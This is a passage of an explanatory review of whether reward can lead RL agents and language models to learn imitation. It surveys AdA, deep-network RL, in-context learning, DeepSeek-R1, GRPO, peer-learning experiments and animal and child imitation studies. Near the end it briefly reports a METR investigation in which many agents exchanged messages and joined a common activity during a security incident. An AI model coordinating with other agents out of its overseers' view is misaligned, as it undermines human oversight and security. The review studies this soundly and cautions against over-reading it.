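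When both learned from scratch, a network with 265 million transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. The team then used distillation, training the larger network for the first 4 billion steps to match the action probabilities of a smaller, already trained network. With distillation, the larger network clearly did better.

Distillation is a kind of imitation learning, because it trains a network to match another policy. Networks of every size in the comparison first learned from the same teacher, which had already been trained to adapt within an episode. The experiment therefore shows how size improves this ability, but not how large a network must be to acquire it from reward alone.

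### Demonstrations from the inside

The team also tested whether AdA could use a kind of demonstration it had never trained with. During the first trial, an expert controlled AdA's body while AdA received its usual observations. The expert was a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks. AdA then acted on its own in the remaining trials.

On the median task, AdA scored higher with a demonstration than without one, however many trials it had. But in the second trial it did worse than the expert had just done. Demonstrations helped most with short solutions. In a task that required bringing together two objects of the same colour, AdA normally tried objects until it found the right pair. After a demonstration, it chose the right pair immediately. When a solution involved three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. Demonstrations of long routes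 did not help either, probably because they did not fit in its memory.

Human demonstrations gave similar results on six selected tasks. In one, AdA had to fetch a yellow cube but tended to head for a black one. After a person demonstrated the task, it went to the yellow cube and did better than the person. In two tasks that required it to move objects without touching them, AdA still failed after seeing a person succeed.

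AdA could learn something from another's behaviour without any change in its weights, but its task was much easier than that of Kokotajlo's Level 3 creature. AdA saw the demonstration from its own point of view, and its usual inputs include its last action and latest reward. It did not have to recognise another agent, translate a movement seen from outside into one of its own, or work out whether the other agent had succeeded. In effect, the demonstration gave AdA the memory of a successful trial, and it had already learned in training to use such memories. The team did not compare networks of different sizes on this test, so we do not know whether larger ones make better use of demonstrations.

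Another version of AdA came closer to the conditions for learned imitation. Half of its training tasks were for one player and half were for two players with the same goal. One player could sometimes see rules that were hidden from the other, so a player might have gained by watching its partner. The team designed three test tasks to measure this kind of imitation but reported no separate scores for them.

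The shared goal may have discouraged copying, since the uninformed player gets the reward even if it leaves all the work to its partner. Two copies of AdA scored higher together than AdA did with a partner that moved at random, but two competent players can finish sooner by dividing the work, without learning from each other.

### Deeper networks with nobody to copy

More recent work has found that larger networks can produce new kinds of behaviour. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated robots to reach goals, using networks with between 4 and 1,024 layers. Most RL networks have between two and five. The scores below are the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal:

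| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like robot, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Human-like robot, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Four-legged robot, winding maze | 11.4 | 286 |
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |

In several tasks, performance jumped once the network reached a particular depth. On open ground, the humanoid robot fell over or threw itself towards the goal when its network had 4 layers, and walked upright when it had 16. In the U-shaped maze, a robot with a 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall.

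The robots discovered these behaviours without demonstrations, and none of the ten tasks contained another agent, so the experiment does not show a move from Level 2 to Level 3. It does make it more plausible that an ability could appear suddenly at a certain network size. If copying appeared this way, we could infer little about a large network from a small one's failure to copy.

The results also depended on the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues used contrastive RL, which trains part of the network to distinguish the states that followed an action from states in other episodes. The policy learns to choose actions that this part associates with the goal. The network can therefore learn from an episode in which it never reaches the goal, much as it can with a prediction loss. Versions of two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, gained nothing from more than four layers.

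The number of parameters was a poor guide to performance. In the three environments where the researchers compared depth with width, networks with 8 layers of 256 units did better than the widest networks with 4 layers. A network with 4 layers of 2,048 units has about 35 million parameters, while even one with 32 layers of 256 units has only about 2 million.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether a deeper network could make up for poor data. One network explored, and a deep and a shallow network both learned from the data it collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did badly when the explorer was shallow, because the data did not cover enough of the environment. An agent that rarely sees a competent demonstrator may have the same problem, however large its network is.

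Researchers still disagree about how well RL scales in general. The *‘RL scaling’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists two works from 2025 titled *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* and *Q-Learning Is Not yet Scalable*.

### More agents to watch

Adding demonstrators helps only if they provide more information. Suppose each demonstrator chooses the right branch of a fork 60% of the time. If they choose independently, an agent that follows the majority will be right about 65% of the time with three demonstrators and 75% with eleven. If the others all copy the first, the agent will be right 60% of the time, however many demonstrators there are.

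*Learning Through Imitation* (2026), a behavioural experiment, found a similar limit. Larger groups did better than groups of four when participants could see both what others did and the information they had received, but group size made no difference when participants could see only others' actions. The experiment did not train RL agents, but it suggests that filling a simulated world with agents that copy one another would not give a learner much more to copy.

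### When networks memorise and when they learn

Supervised training, in which the network receives the correct answer to every example, gives clearer evidence about when learning within an episode appears. The equivalent ability there is in-context learning, where the network learns from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers to predict numbers. In each task, a hidden rule related eight inputs to an output, with some random noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict the output for each new one.

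It could do this in two ways, which we can illustrate with a single input. Suppose that training used only the rules y = x and y = −x, and the network now sees the points (1, 3) and (2, 6), which come from the new rule y = 3x. If it has memorised the two old rules, it will choose the closer one and continue with y = x. If it has learned to fit a line, it will estimate the slope from the points:

Σxy / (Σx² + σ²) = 15 / 5.25 ≈ 2.86

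Here σ² = 0.25 is the variance of the noise, and it pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. Similarly, an agent watching a demonstrator could either recognise which of several familiar routes the demonstrator is taking or learn a new one. Both would look like copying until the demonstrator took a route the agent had never seen.

When trained on up to about 64 rules, the transformers behaved as if they had memorised them. They became better at new rules as the number of training rules grew, and the researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Training on more examples made the network better at learning new rules above this threshold, but more reliant on the rules it knew below it.

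For a smaller network, the threshold was only about 2,900 rules. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks had higher thresholds and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered them. With 10,000 rules, the smaller network would be above its threshold and the larger one below, so increasing network size alone would favour memorising over learning.

Kirsch and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, described transitions between memorising, recognising a known task and general learning. Changing either the number of tasks or the size of the network could cause a transition. Later work has continued to vary the training data. For example, *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) trains a transformer on several smaller datasets from different domains to study how well it generalises.

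In-context learning can also disappear during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on data that let them find the right answer using either the examples in their input or information stored in their weights. The networks first learned to use the examples, but with further training they came to rely on their weights instead, while their performance on the training objective kept improving. This happened in networks of various sizes.

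Newer studies treat the two methods as competitors. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) lists some of them. One attributes the change from memorising to generalising to differences in how fast networks learn to do each. Another attributes both the appearance and the disappearance of in-context learning to a mix of competition and cooperation between strategies.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

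An RL agent that always faced the same task could also stop copying once its weights had stored the answer. In the small worlds of GoalCycle3D, where the order of the spheres varied, the agent instead stopped copying because it had learned to find the order by itself.

The threshold of about 16,000 to 33,000 rules is a poor guide to how many tasks an RL agent needs. AdA still benefited when its pool grew from 200 million tasks to 25 billion, though many of those tasks may have been very similar.

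Supervised training also avoids most of the difficulties of learning to copy. The network receives an answer after every example, and the examples are always relevant and in a form it can use. An RL agent may wait a very long time for its first reward. Its behaviour also affects what it sees, so if it learns early to stand still, more training will mostly give it more experience of standing still.

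The supervised results are therefore some evidence about which strategy training will favour once a network can use either, but they don't show whether an RL agent will discover that copying increases its reward.

### The missing experiment

Testing whether network size alone produces imitation would require varying it while keeping the reward, tasks and demonstrators the same. No published experiment appears to have done this and measured learned imitation, though the literature is large and one may exist. *One-Shot High-Fidelity Imitation* (Paine et al., 2018), listed in the *'RL scaling' directory*, describes training large networks with RL to copy a demonstration after seeing it once. Because that training aimed at faithful copying, it cannot show whether agents learn to copy when the objective doesn't require it.

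A small grid world would be a practical start, since AdA and its teacher took about five weeks to train on 64 specialised chips. The agent could search for a hidden sequence of goals that changes in every episode. Scripted demonstrators would know the sequence, but some would be unreliable, and all would disappear partway through some episodes. The agent would be rewarded only when it reached the goals itself, and its training would include no loss for predicting or locating other agents.

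Researchers could then train networks with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 million parameters. They should widen the layers rather than add more, as the Adaptive Agents Team did, because extra layers can also lengthen a transformer's memory. They should also choose a suitable learning rate for each size, since a large network might otherwise fail only because its learning rate suited a small one.

They would also need to repeat the experiment with different numbers of tasks, such as 100, 10,000 and a million, in case larger networks need more variety before they stop memorising. They should save the weights throughout training and test each saved version to see whether copying appears and then disappears. They should compare the networks both after equal numbers of steps and after equal amounts of computation.

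Distillation would spoil the comparison because the student would learn to copy others from a teacher that already did so, or to ignore them from a teacher that had always trained alone. The large networks would therefore have to learn from scratch, which may require design improvements like those that let Wang and colleagues train very deep networks.

With the weights fixed, the researchers would test each agent on new sequences under several conditions:

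| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Sequence visible, no demonstrator | Whether the network can do the task at all when it knows the answer |
| Sequence hidden, no demonstrator | How well the agent manages alone |
| Demonstrator visible throughout | Whether it benefits from company |
| Demonstrator leaves halfway | Whether it remembers what it saw |
| Demonstrator uses one of two equally good solutions | Whether it adopts the solution it saw |
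| Good and bad demonstrators together | Whether it copies selectively |
| Goals light up in the right order with no demonstrator | Whether it needs another agent or only the visible effects |

The demonstrator should sometimes work in a separate but identical room. An agent that had learned to copy could then repeat the sequence in its own room, while one that only goes where others are would gain nothing. Keßler and colleagues also distinguish imitation from local enhancement, in which the presence of others draws an animal to a place.

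The measure of cultural transmission would not be enough, since a larger network might score lower just because it was better at solving the task alone. The test with two equally good solutions avoids part of this problem. An agent that ignored the demonstrator would still choose the same solution about half the time, while one that always copied would choose it every time.

In Goal Cycle, some runs succeeded and others learned nothing, so the researchers should report how many runs learned to copy at each size as well as the average score. They would need about 23 runs at each size, since five would be too few, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 60% in the share of runs that learn to copy, at the 5% significance level. Testing five sizes with three numbers of tasks each would take 345 runs.

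If larger networks learned to copy more often than smaller ones regardless of the number of tasks, size would be the likely cause. If they did so only with a million tasks, size would help only when the tasks were varied enough. If small networks also learned to copy when they trained for longer, size would only affect how soon the ability appeared.

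## Language models: imitation first, reinforcement learning afterwards

The strongest AI systems in 2026 are language models. Their developers first train a network to predict text that people have written, which is imitation learning, and use RL only afterwards. A language model can therefore copy before it has received any reward, which makes it a poor test of whether reward can produce imitation. But we can still ask how RL affects an existing ability to copy.

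### Copying before any reward

In the first stage, called pretraining, the network reads part of a document and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training reduces the sum

−Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that the writer actually used. This is the formula for behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the observation and the next token as the action. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training data.

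Pretraining also teaches the network to copy from earlier text in its context, because documents often contain repetition. If a worksheet shows two equations solved by the same method, a network that uses the first solution to predict the second will have a lower loss. This leads to in-context learning, in which a model that is given a few solved examples in its prompt applies the same method to a new problem. GPT-3 could do this in 2020, when OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

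This ability carries over to new tasks, which is one of the five tests of learned imitation. But it fails another test, that no training objective required copying, because pretraining's only objective is to match what a person wrote.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to isolating what reward adds. To make R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it applied RL directly to a pretrained model, without first training the model on worked solutions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct answers and for keeping to a required format, both of which simple rules could check.

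R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed several languages. It got no reward for writing as people do, so its writing could become less like that of its human demonstrators, much as the agent in GoalCycle3D came to behave differently from its demonstrator bot.

To fix this, DeepSeek went back to imitation and trained the full R1 model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before applying RL. The researchers then had the model generate many solutions, selected the best, and trained it on these and other material, about 800,000 samples in all. A second stage of RL aimed to make it more helpful and less harmful. Because training alternated between imitation and RL, we cannot attribute any particular habit of R1 to reward alone.

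### When worked examples do harm

A model that reasons better may not make better use of examples. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek was concerned that the usual worked examples lowered its reasoning models' performance, so it evaluated them without any. The paper also cites similar advice in OpenAI's guide to its own reasoning models.

The usual examples may have been too poor, because people had prepared them for weaker models. To test this, Wang and colleagues used R1's detailed solutions to problems closely related to the one the model had to solve. They gave these examples to five models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond). Accuracy fell for every model on both tests. In mathematics, one example reduced it by roughly 6 to 16% and three examples by up to 35%.

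The models sometimes copied too literally. In one case, the example and the new problem both involved the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups with sums close to 18, and the model did the same in the new problem, although that problem was about divisibility by 22 and needed a different condition. In another case, the example listed all pairs of neighbours to apply a rule about them. The new problem prohibited choosing three chairs in a row, but the model prohibited choosing any two neighbouring chairs and did not list the chairs in the same way.

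So these models could still copy, but they were bad at judging when two situations were alike, which Kokotajlo's Level 3 requires. They did better when the researchers had them compare the example with the new problem, write down which methods carried over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 scored 48% in mathematics, compared with 34% without examples.

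These experiments do not show that RL caused the problem. Two of the five models had learned by distillation from R1's solutions, and the researchers did not test the same model before and after RL. A model that can already solve most problems alone also has less to gain from an example, but the example may still mislead it.

### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

If RL only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, any copying by the trained model must have come from pretraining. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found evidence for this view. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. With a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

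pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 15.5% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solves about 96% of such problems on average, while the RL-trained model solves only half.

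Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models and RL algorithms. The RL-trained models did better than the pretrained models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The pretrained models could already produce the reasoning that the RL-trained models used. Distillation, by contrast, added new patterns of reasoning from the teacher.

This measure is weak in one respect, because a model with enough attempts may get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer 63% of the time. But luck cannot explain all the results, because the researchers also tested programming, where a wrong method is much less likely to pass.

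The most useful reply comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They used artificial reasoning tasks to control the training data at each stage. They found that RL could reliably transfer reasoning to a new context, provided pretraining had included a small but sufficient amount of that context. On this account, RL can extend an ability only if pretraining has already produced some of it.

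Other experiments suggest that RL can train models to combine existing skills in new ways. In the Countdown game, a model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, as in (3 + 5) × (4 − 2) = 16. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that RL-trained models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and could use new arrangements of operations. They still had trouble with some arrangements, particularly those nested to the right, such as 3 + (5 × (4 − 2)).

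*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into chains of two and trained models on them. On chains of three, the smallest model then reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on single problems, and the largest reached 78%, compared with 58%. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they do not rule out that the pretrained models would have succeeded occasionally in hundreds of tries.

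Whether RL adds the ability to imitate or sharpens an existing one may make little practical difference. On the ten-step path from the theory section, an agent with a stronger tendency to copy was far more likely to succeed. If RL strengthened this tendency in a language model, the model could behave very differently even though the ability came from pretraining.

### A group of eight failures

RL can sharpen an ability only if the model sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model make several attempts at the same problem and compares them. If attempt k receives reward rₖ, its advantage is

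Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With one success in eight, the mean reward is 0.125, so the success has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the reward provides no gradient.

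At a success chance of 0.1%, the probability that a group of eight contains no success is 0.999⁸, or about 99.2%.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with no success | Groups with only successes | Groups that provide a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |

Making the groups larger helps only slowly. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, about 97% of groups of 32 attempts would still contain no success, and the model would need 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one. This is the same problem as the key and the door, but pretraining makes it much less common because a language model rarely starts from random behaviour.

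### Learning from another model's solutions

One remedy is to add a stronger model's successful solution to the group, as Yan and colleagues (2025) did with a method called LUFFY in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which compares LUFFY with another method, describes each LUFFY group as containing one solution from the teacher and seven of the learner's own attempts. If all seven attempts fail, the teacher's solution still has an advantage of +2.65, so the group provides a gradient.

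On its own, this did not help. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the results were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| RL on the learner's own attempts | 45.5 |
| With the teacher's solutions added | 44.4 |
| With the teacher's solutions and a reshaped objective | 47.8 |
| The same, without the usual limit on updates | 50.1 |
| Reshaped objective, without the teacher's solutions | 42.0 |

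The objective had to change because RL on another policy's actions usually weights each action by a ratio, here the learner's probability divided by the teacher's. Suppose the teacher was almost certain of a step to which the learner gives a probability of only 1%. The gradient from this step is scaled by about 0.01, while a step that the learner would have taken 90% of the time counts about 90 times as much. The learner would mostly practise what it already does and neglect the steps it most needs to learn.

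LUFFY transforms the ratio to give unlikely steps more weight. For example, if the objective replaces a ratio x with x / (x + 0.1), the unfamiliar step gets a weight of about 0.083 and the familiar one about 0.090, so the two influence the learner almost equally.

The reshaped objective helped only when there was a teacher, so the improvement depended on the teacher's solutions. But this is not learned imitation, because the objective itself makes the teacher's solution more likely and the learning takes place in the weights. The learner also receives credit for actions that another model took, whereas the agents in Goal Cycle had to reach the goals themselves.

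*Reuse your FLOPs* describes training in which the model continues from the start of an existing solution, which makes a first success more likely. If someone supplied the first seven steps of the ten-step path, an agent that chose at random would complete it once in 64 attempts on average, and about 12% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The agent would still be learning to finish a solution, not to seek out and follow another agent.

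### Training beside reliable and unreliable peers

A closer test of learned imitation would show a model what its peers have done, reward it only for its own answer, and check whether it learns whom to follow. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way in *Epistemic Context Learning*. In their first experiments, the model saw how two peers had answered five earlier questions, then saw a new question with the peers' answers, sometimes including their reasoning. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, but the record did not show which, so the model had to judge for itself.

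The researchers used two models with about 3 billion parameters each, which is very small by 2026 standards. They tested both models before and after GRPO, with peers and alone. Subtracting the score alone from the score with peers who showed their reasoning gives the benefit of company, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, mathematics | +5.3 | +21.6 |
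| Llama 3.2, mathematics | −2.7 | +48.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, programming | 0 | +23.0 |
| Llama 3.2, programming | +41.9 | +40.6 |

In three of the four cases, RL made the models much better at using their peers, although they were never rewarded for agreeing with anyone. The second case exaggerates the effect because RL alone made Llama worse at mathematics, but the benefit would still be about 35 points measured against the untrained model.

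To see whether the models trusted the peer with the better record, Zhou and colleagues reversed the peers' roles on the final question, so that the previously reliable peer was wrong and the other was right. In another test, both peers were wrong. The results for Qwen in mathematics were:

| Final question | Peers give answers only | Peers also show reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The reliable peer is right | 73.0% | 86.5% |
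| Roles reversed | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

The model did only slightly worse when the roles were reversed. It would have done very badly if it had relied on the better record, so it must have been evaluating the answers themselves and largely ignoring the record. When both peers were wrong, it did worse than the version trained alone, which scored 64.9%.

Zhou and colleagues call this blind conformity. But in training, one of the two peers was always right, so a model could earn full reward by choosing between their answers without considering a third. The agent in GoalCycle3D followed bad demonstrators for a similar reason. Training with some questions that both peers got wrong might have made the model more independent.

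The researchers instead divided the task into two stages. The model first saw only the record and wrote a summary of each peer's reliability. It then answered the new question using the summary, without seeing the record again. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer, this raised Qwen's mathematics score with visible reasoning from 86.5% to 94.6%. Adding a reward for naming the reliable peer raised the score to 100%. When the researchers added this reward without separating the stages, scores fell, because the model guessed the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

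These tests were small. All the mathematics percentages are multiples of 1/37, so that test probably had 37 questions, and the difference between 86.5% and 94.6% would be only three questions.

The team also ran a harder version with four peers, of which one gave correct answers and three gave plausible wrong ones. On general knowledge questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 70% alone, 79% when it saw the peers' reasoning but no record, and 90% with the two-stage method. The extra reward made no difference here. On difficult science questions, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 52.5% both alone and with the two-stage method plus the extra reward, so the gains are not dependable.

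In this experiment, models learned from reward to use what others had done, but they learned which of those others to rely on only when the researchers made them examine the record separately. Even then, they were mostly choosing among answers, which is simpler than reproducing a long series of actions.

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, also trained models with GRPO while showing them peers' answers. This training gave the best overall performance of the methods they tried, but made the models less robust to social influence than they were before training. They measured robustness by how much a model's accuracy changed when peers were present.

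The test cannshow whether the models learned to follow competent peers. A peer gained "trust" by agreeing with the model's own past answers, whether or not those were correct. On the final question, the program chose at random whether each peer would agree or disagree. A peer's record therefore didn't help predict whether it would be right, so it made sense to ignore it.

### Learning from a teacher's corrections

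In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to solve mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model. The teacher commented on the student's attempts and had the correct answer, the kind of privileged information that had helped agents in simulated worlds. The student received reward only if it reached a valid solution within four turns.

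The main student was Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. After training, it kept improving over conversations of up to ten turns. It also made better use of feedback on programming problems, and a student trained on programming made better use of feedback in mathematics. RL with single attempts did not have this effect, even with four times as many attempts per problem.

The researchers then tested the students on mathematics problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. The untrained model solved 62.7% of them, a model trained by RL on single attempts solved 63.7%, and the model trained in conversation solved 69.9%. When given the whole problem at once, the two RL-trained models scored nearly the same, 94.4% and 94.1%. Training in conversation therefore improved the student's use of what others told it more than its ability in mathematics.

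Cook and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the student's side of successful conversations. It solved 67.1% of the problems in pieces, so imitation learning helped, but RL helped more. During training, a copy of the student worked about as well as a stronger teacher, provided it had the privileged information.

This is good evidence that reward can improve social learning in a language model and that the improvement carries over to a different subject. But the student learned from explanations, not by copying the teacher's actions, and the teacher was there to help, unlike a demonstrator pursuing its own goal. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a similar method as relying on the model's existing ability to learn from its context and improving it.

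RL can improve learning from one's own attempts in the same way. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes agents that learned to explore over several attempts at a task. They performed 11% better on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% better on Minesweeper and 19% better on a simulated shopping task than agents trained with ordinary RL. As with the agents in small worlds, this training could reduce the need for others' examples.

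### Models that may choose whom to copy

In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) studied how existing models copy without being told to. They kept the weights fixed, so the experiments show how trained models behave but not which part of training produced that behavior.

In the first experiment, ten copies of a model each chose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at what one peer had last chosen and how much it had earned. Each agent had a limited number of tokens per round for thinking, observing and choosing. A hand-written program that could observe peers earned more than one that could not, so copying was worthwhile here.

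The three language models gained no clear advantage from observing peers. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, agents that could observe peers earned 20.7% less than agents that could not. In 93.2% of the comparable cases, the option they copied was better than the best one they had found alone, but the group soon settled on a few options and stopped exploring the rest, as Rogers' model would predict. Agents running on Qwen3-14B sometimes used so many tokens deciding whether to observe that they had none left to choose an option. They made a valid choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for agents working alone.

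In the second experiment, agents in groups of five wrote and improved instructions for themselves, and could copy one another's. Agents using GPT-OSS-120B copied in 36% of rounds. They used about a third fewer tokens for learning than agents working alone, but did not become more accurate. By the end, all five agents in a group typically used instructions descended from a single early revision. Agents using GLM-5.3-Flash copied in only 8% of rounds and improved sooner than agents working alone, which later caught up.

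The timing of observations also mattered. When the researchers allowed each GLM agent exactly four observations, agents that spread them over the whole run finished 2.4 points ahead of those that used all four in the first ten rounds. The later observations came after peers had had time to produce something worth copying.

At equal cost, groups did not clearly outperform agents working alone with either model. Jha and colleagues found that agents copied selectively, and that copying often helped the copier but did not reliably help the group. This is closer to the result of Rogers' model than to the success of a single learner beside an expert.

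Models also seem to rely on others more when they are less able to answer on their own. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that each of twelve models tended to conform most to a group's answers on the tasks that were hardest for other models. Copying when uncertain is one of Laland's rules. A language model could have learned it from reward, or from the many people in its training data who defer to others when unsure.

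### Agents outside the laboratory

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and joined a common activity during a security incident. This does not prove that RL agents start to learn from each other once they are capable enough.

But human writing is full of people who ask for advice, answer messages, pass on what worked and join what others are doing. A network trained to predict such text may do the same when it is placed among other agents, because such text usually continues that way. RL may have strengthened this tendency, weakened it or left it unchanged, and we could see the same behaviour in each case. Agents with similar goals may also choose the same action independently, or follow a request without learning anything from whoever made it.

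Unlike the untrained networks in the grid worlds, a language model has already learned many human habits when RL begins. To find out what reward contributed, researchers would have to test the same model with the same peers before and after RL, and repeat the test with the peers' messages hidden or replaced by bad advice. Even if the model clearly imitated its peers more after RL, this would show only that reward can strengthen imitation in a model already trained to imitate.

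## Evidence from animals and people

A language model can copy before it receives any reward. Kokotajlo's ladder takes its order from living things, so it matters whether they can also copy before any reward. If animals and children learn to imitate through rewards and simple associations, an RL agent might do so too. If they rely on a mechanism that evolved for imitation, a developer might have to supply one. The evidence favours general learning as the explanation for simple copying, but it is much less settled whether this also explains the faithful, wide-ranging imitation seen in humans.

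### Copying as a rewarded habit

In *Social Learning and Imitation* (1941), the psychologists Neal Miller and John Dollard proposed that people and animals learn to copy as they learn any other habit. They put a hungry rat in a T-shaped maze behind a leader rat that they had already trained. Some rats found food only if they turned the same way as the leader, and they gradually learned to follow it. Others found food only if they turned the opposite way, and they learned to do that. This is much like the room with eight doors, with the leader as the demonstrator, because the rats were rewarded for reaching food and not for copying.

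Donald Baer and James Sherman (1964) found that rewarding some imitations can also increase others. A talking puppet praised children for copying it when it nodded its head, moved its mouth or spoke nonsense words. It also pressed a bar, but never praised anyone for copying that. Some of the children began to copy the bar-pressing anyway.

Baer, Peterson and Sherman (1967), in *The development of imitation by reinforcing behavioral similarity to a model*, worked with children with intellectual disabilities who did not imitate spontaneously at all. An adult demonstrated an action and gave the child food only for doing the same. The children needed a great deal of guidance at first, but as they learned more actions, they increasingly copied new ones at the first demonstration.

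This training resembles meta-reinforcement learning, but the adult rewarded the children for matching, so it does not meet the requirement that no objective demand copying. It shows that rewarding imitation can build a general ability to imitate. The rats are more relevant to the question about RL agents, although they learned only which way to turn.

Habit may not fully explain the unrewarded copying either. In a later experiment, six girls were rewarded for copying one adult but never for copying another, and they copied both. Other tests showed that the girls could tell the rewarded actions from the unrewarded ones. They stopped copying the unrewarded ones as soon as someone told them not to, so they may have been doing what they thought the adults expected.

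### One mechanism or two

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has made the most developed case for general learning. Heyes (2012), in *What's Social About Social Learning?*, argues that animals learn from others with the same mechanisms they use to learn alone. These mechanisms are associative, which means that they strengthen or weaken links between an animal's representations of events. She points out that both kinds of learning come in the same three varieties:

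| What the animal experiences | Learning alone | Learning from others |
|---|---|---|
| A single thing | Getting used to a noise | Handling an object after seeing another monkey handle it |
| Two things together | Fearing a tone that comes before a shock | Avoiding snakes after seeing another monkey react to one with fear |
| An action and what comes before or after it | Pressing a lever to get food | Closing a cupboard with a foot after seeing someone else do so |

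In the last row, the observer must turn a movement seen from the outside into one of its own. Heyes suggests that infants learn to do this by watching themselves. An infant that opens its hand also sees the hand open, so a link forms between the sight and the movement. Other people's hands look similar, so seeing one open activates the same link.

If experience creates these links, different experience should change them. People normally have a slight tendency to copy hand movements even when trying to do something else. In one experiment, this automatic copying disappeared after participants practised closing their hands when they saw a hand open, and opening them when they saw one close.

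A follow-up tested whether association was responsible. Associative learning depends on how well one event predicts another, which we can write as

ΔP = P(response | stimulus) − P(response | no stimulus)

All the participants practised the same number of mismatched pairs, but half of them also made the movements equally often with no hand in view. ΔP was 1 − 1 = 0 for this half and 1 − 0 = 1 for the other half. The participants with the extra movements learned significantly less. When a tone comes before a shock, rats likewise learn to fear the tone less if extra shocks occur without it.

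Heyes also cites a survey of 62 primate species, in which species that learned well from others also tended to learn well alone. Other studies found the same pattern among individual zebra finches and pigeons. These correlations are weaker evidence than the experiments with hands, because a more alert or motivated bird might do better at both kinds of learning even if they used different mechanisms.

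### A solitary tortoise

Animals that live alone have been under little pressure to evolve a mechanism for learning from others. Wilkinson, Kuenstner and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning in a non-social reptile (Geochelone carbonaria)*, therefore tested red-footed tortoises, a solitary species, which had to walk around a fence to reach food. All four tortoises that first watched a trained tortoise succeeded, while none of the four that tried by themselves did. Those that had watched also tended to go around the same side as the trained tortoise.

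The experiment used only eight tortoises, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If watching made no difference and four of the eight were going to succeed anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the four that had watched is 1 in 70. According to *Cold-blooded culture?*, a 2025 review of reptile research, it remains unclear how the tortoises learned, though tests suggested that they had learned something general about detours and not just a route.

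Bearded dragons, another mostly solitary reptile, may also copy actions. All eight lizards that watched another lizard open a sliding door then opened it themselves. A control group saw the door open while a lizard stood by, which would have been enough to teach them that the door could move. Kis, Huber and Wilkinson (2014) concluded in *Social learning by imitation in a reptile (Pogona vitticeps)* that the lizards had learned by imitation.

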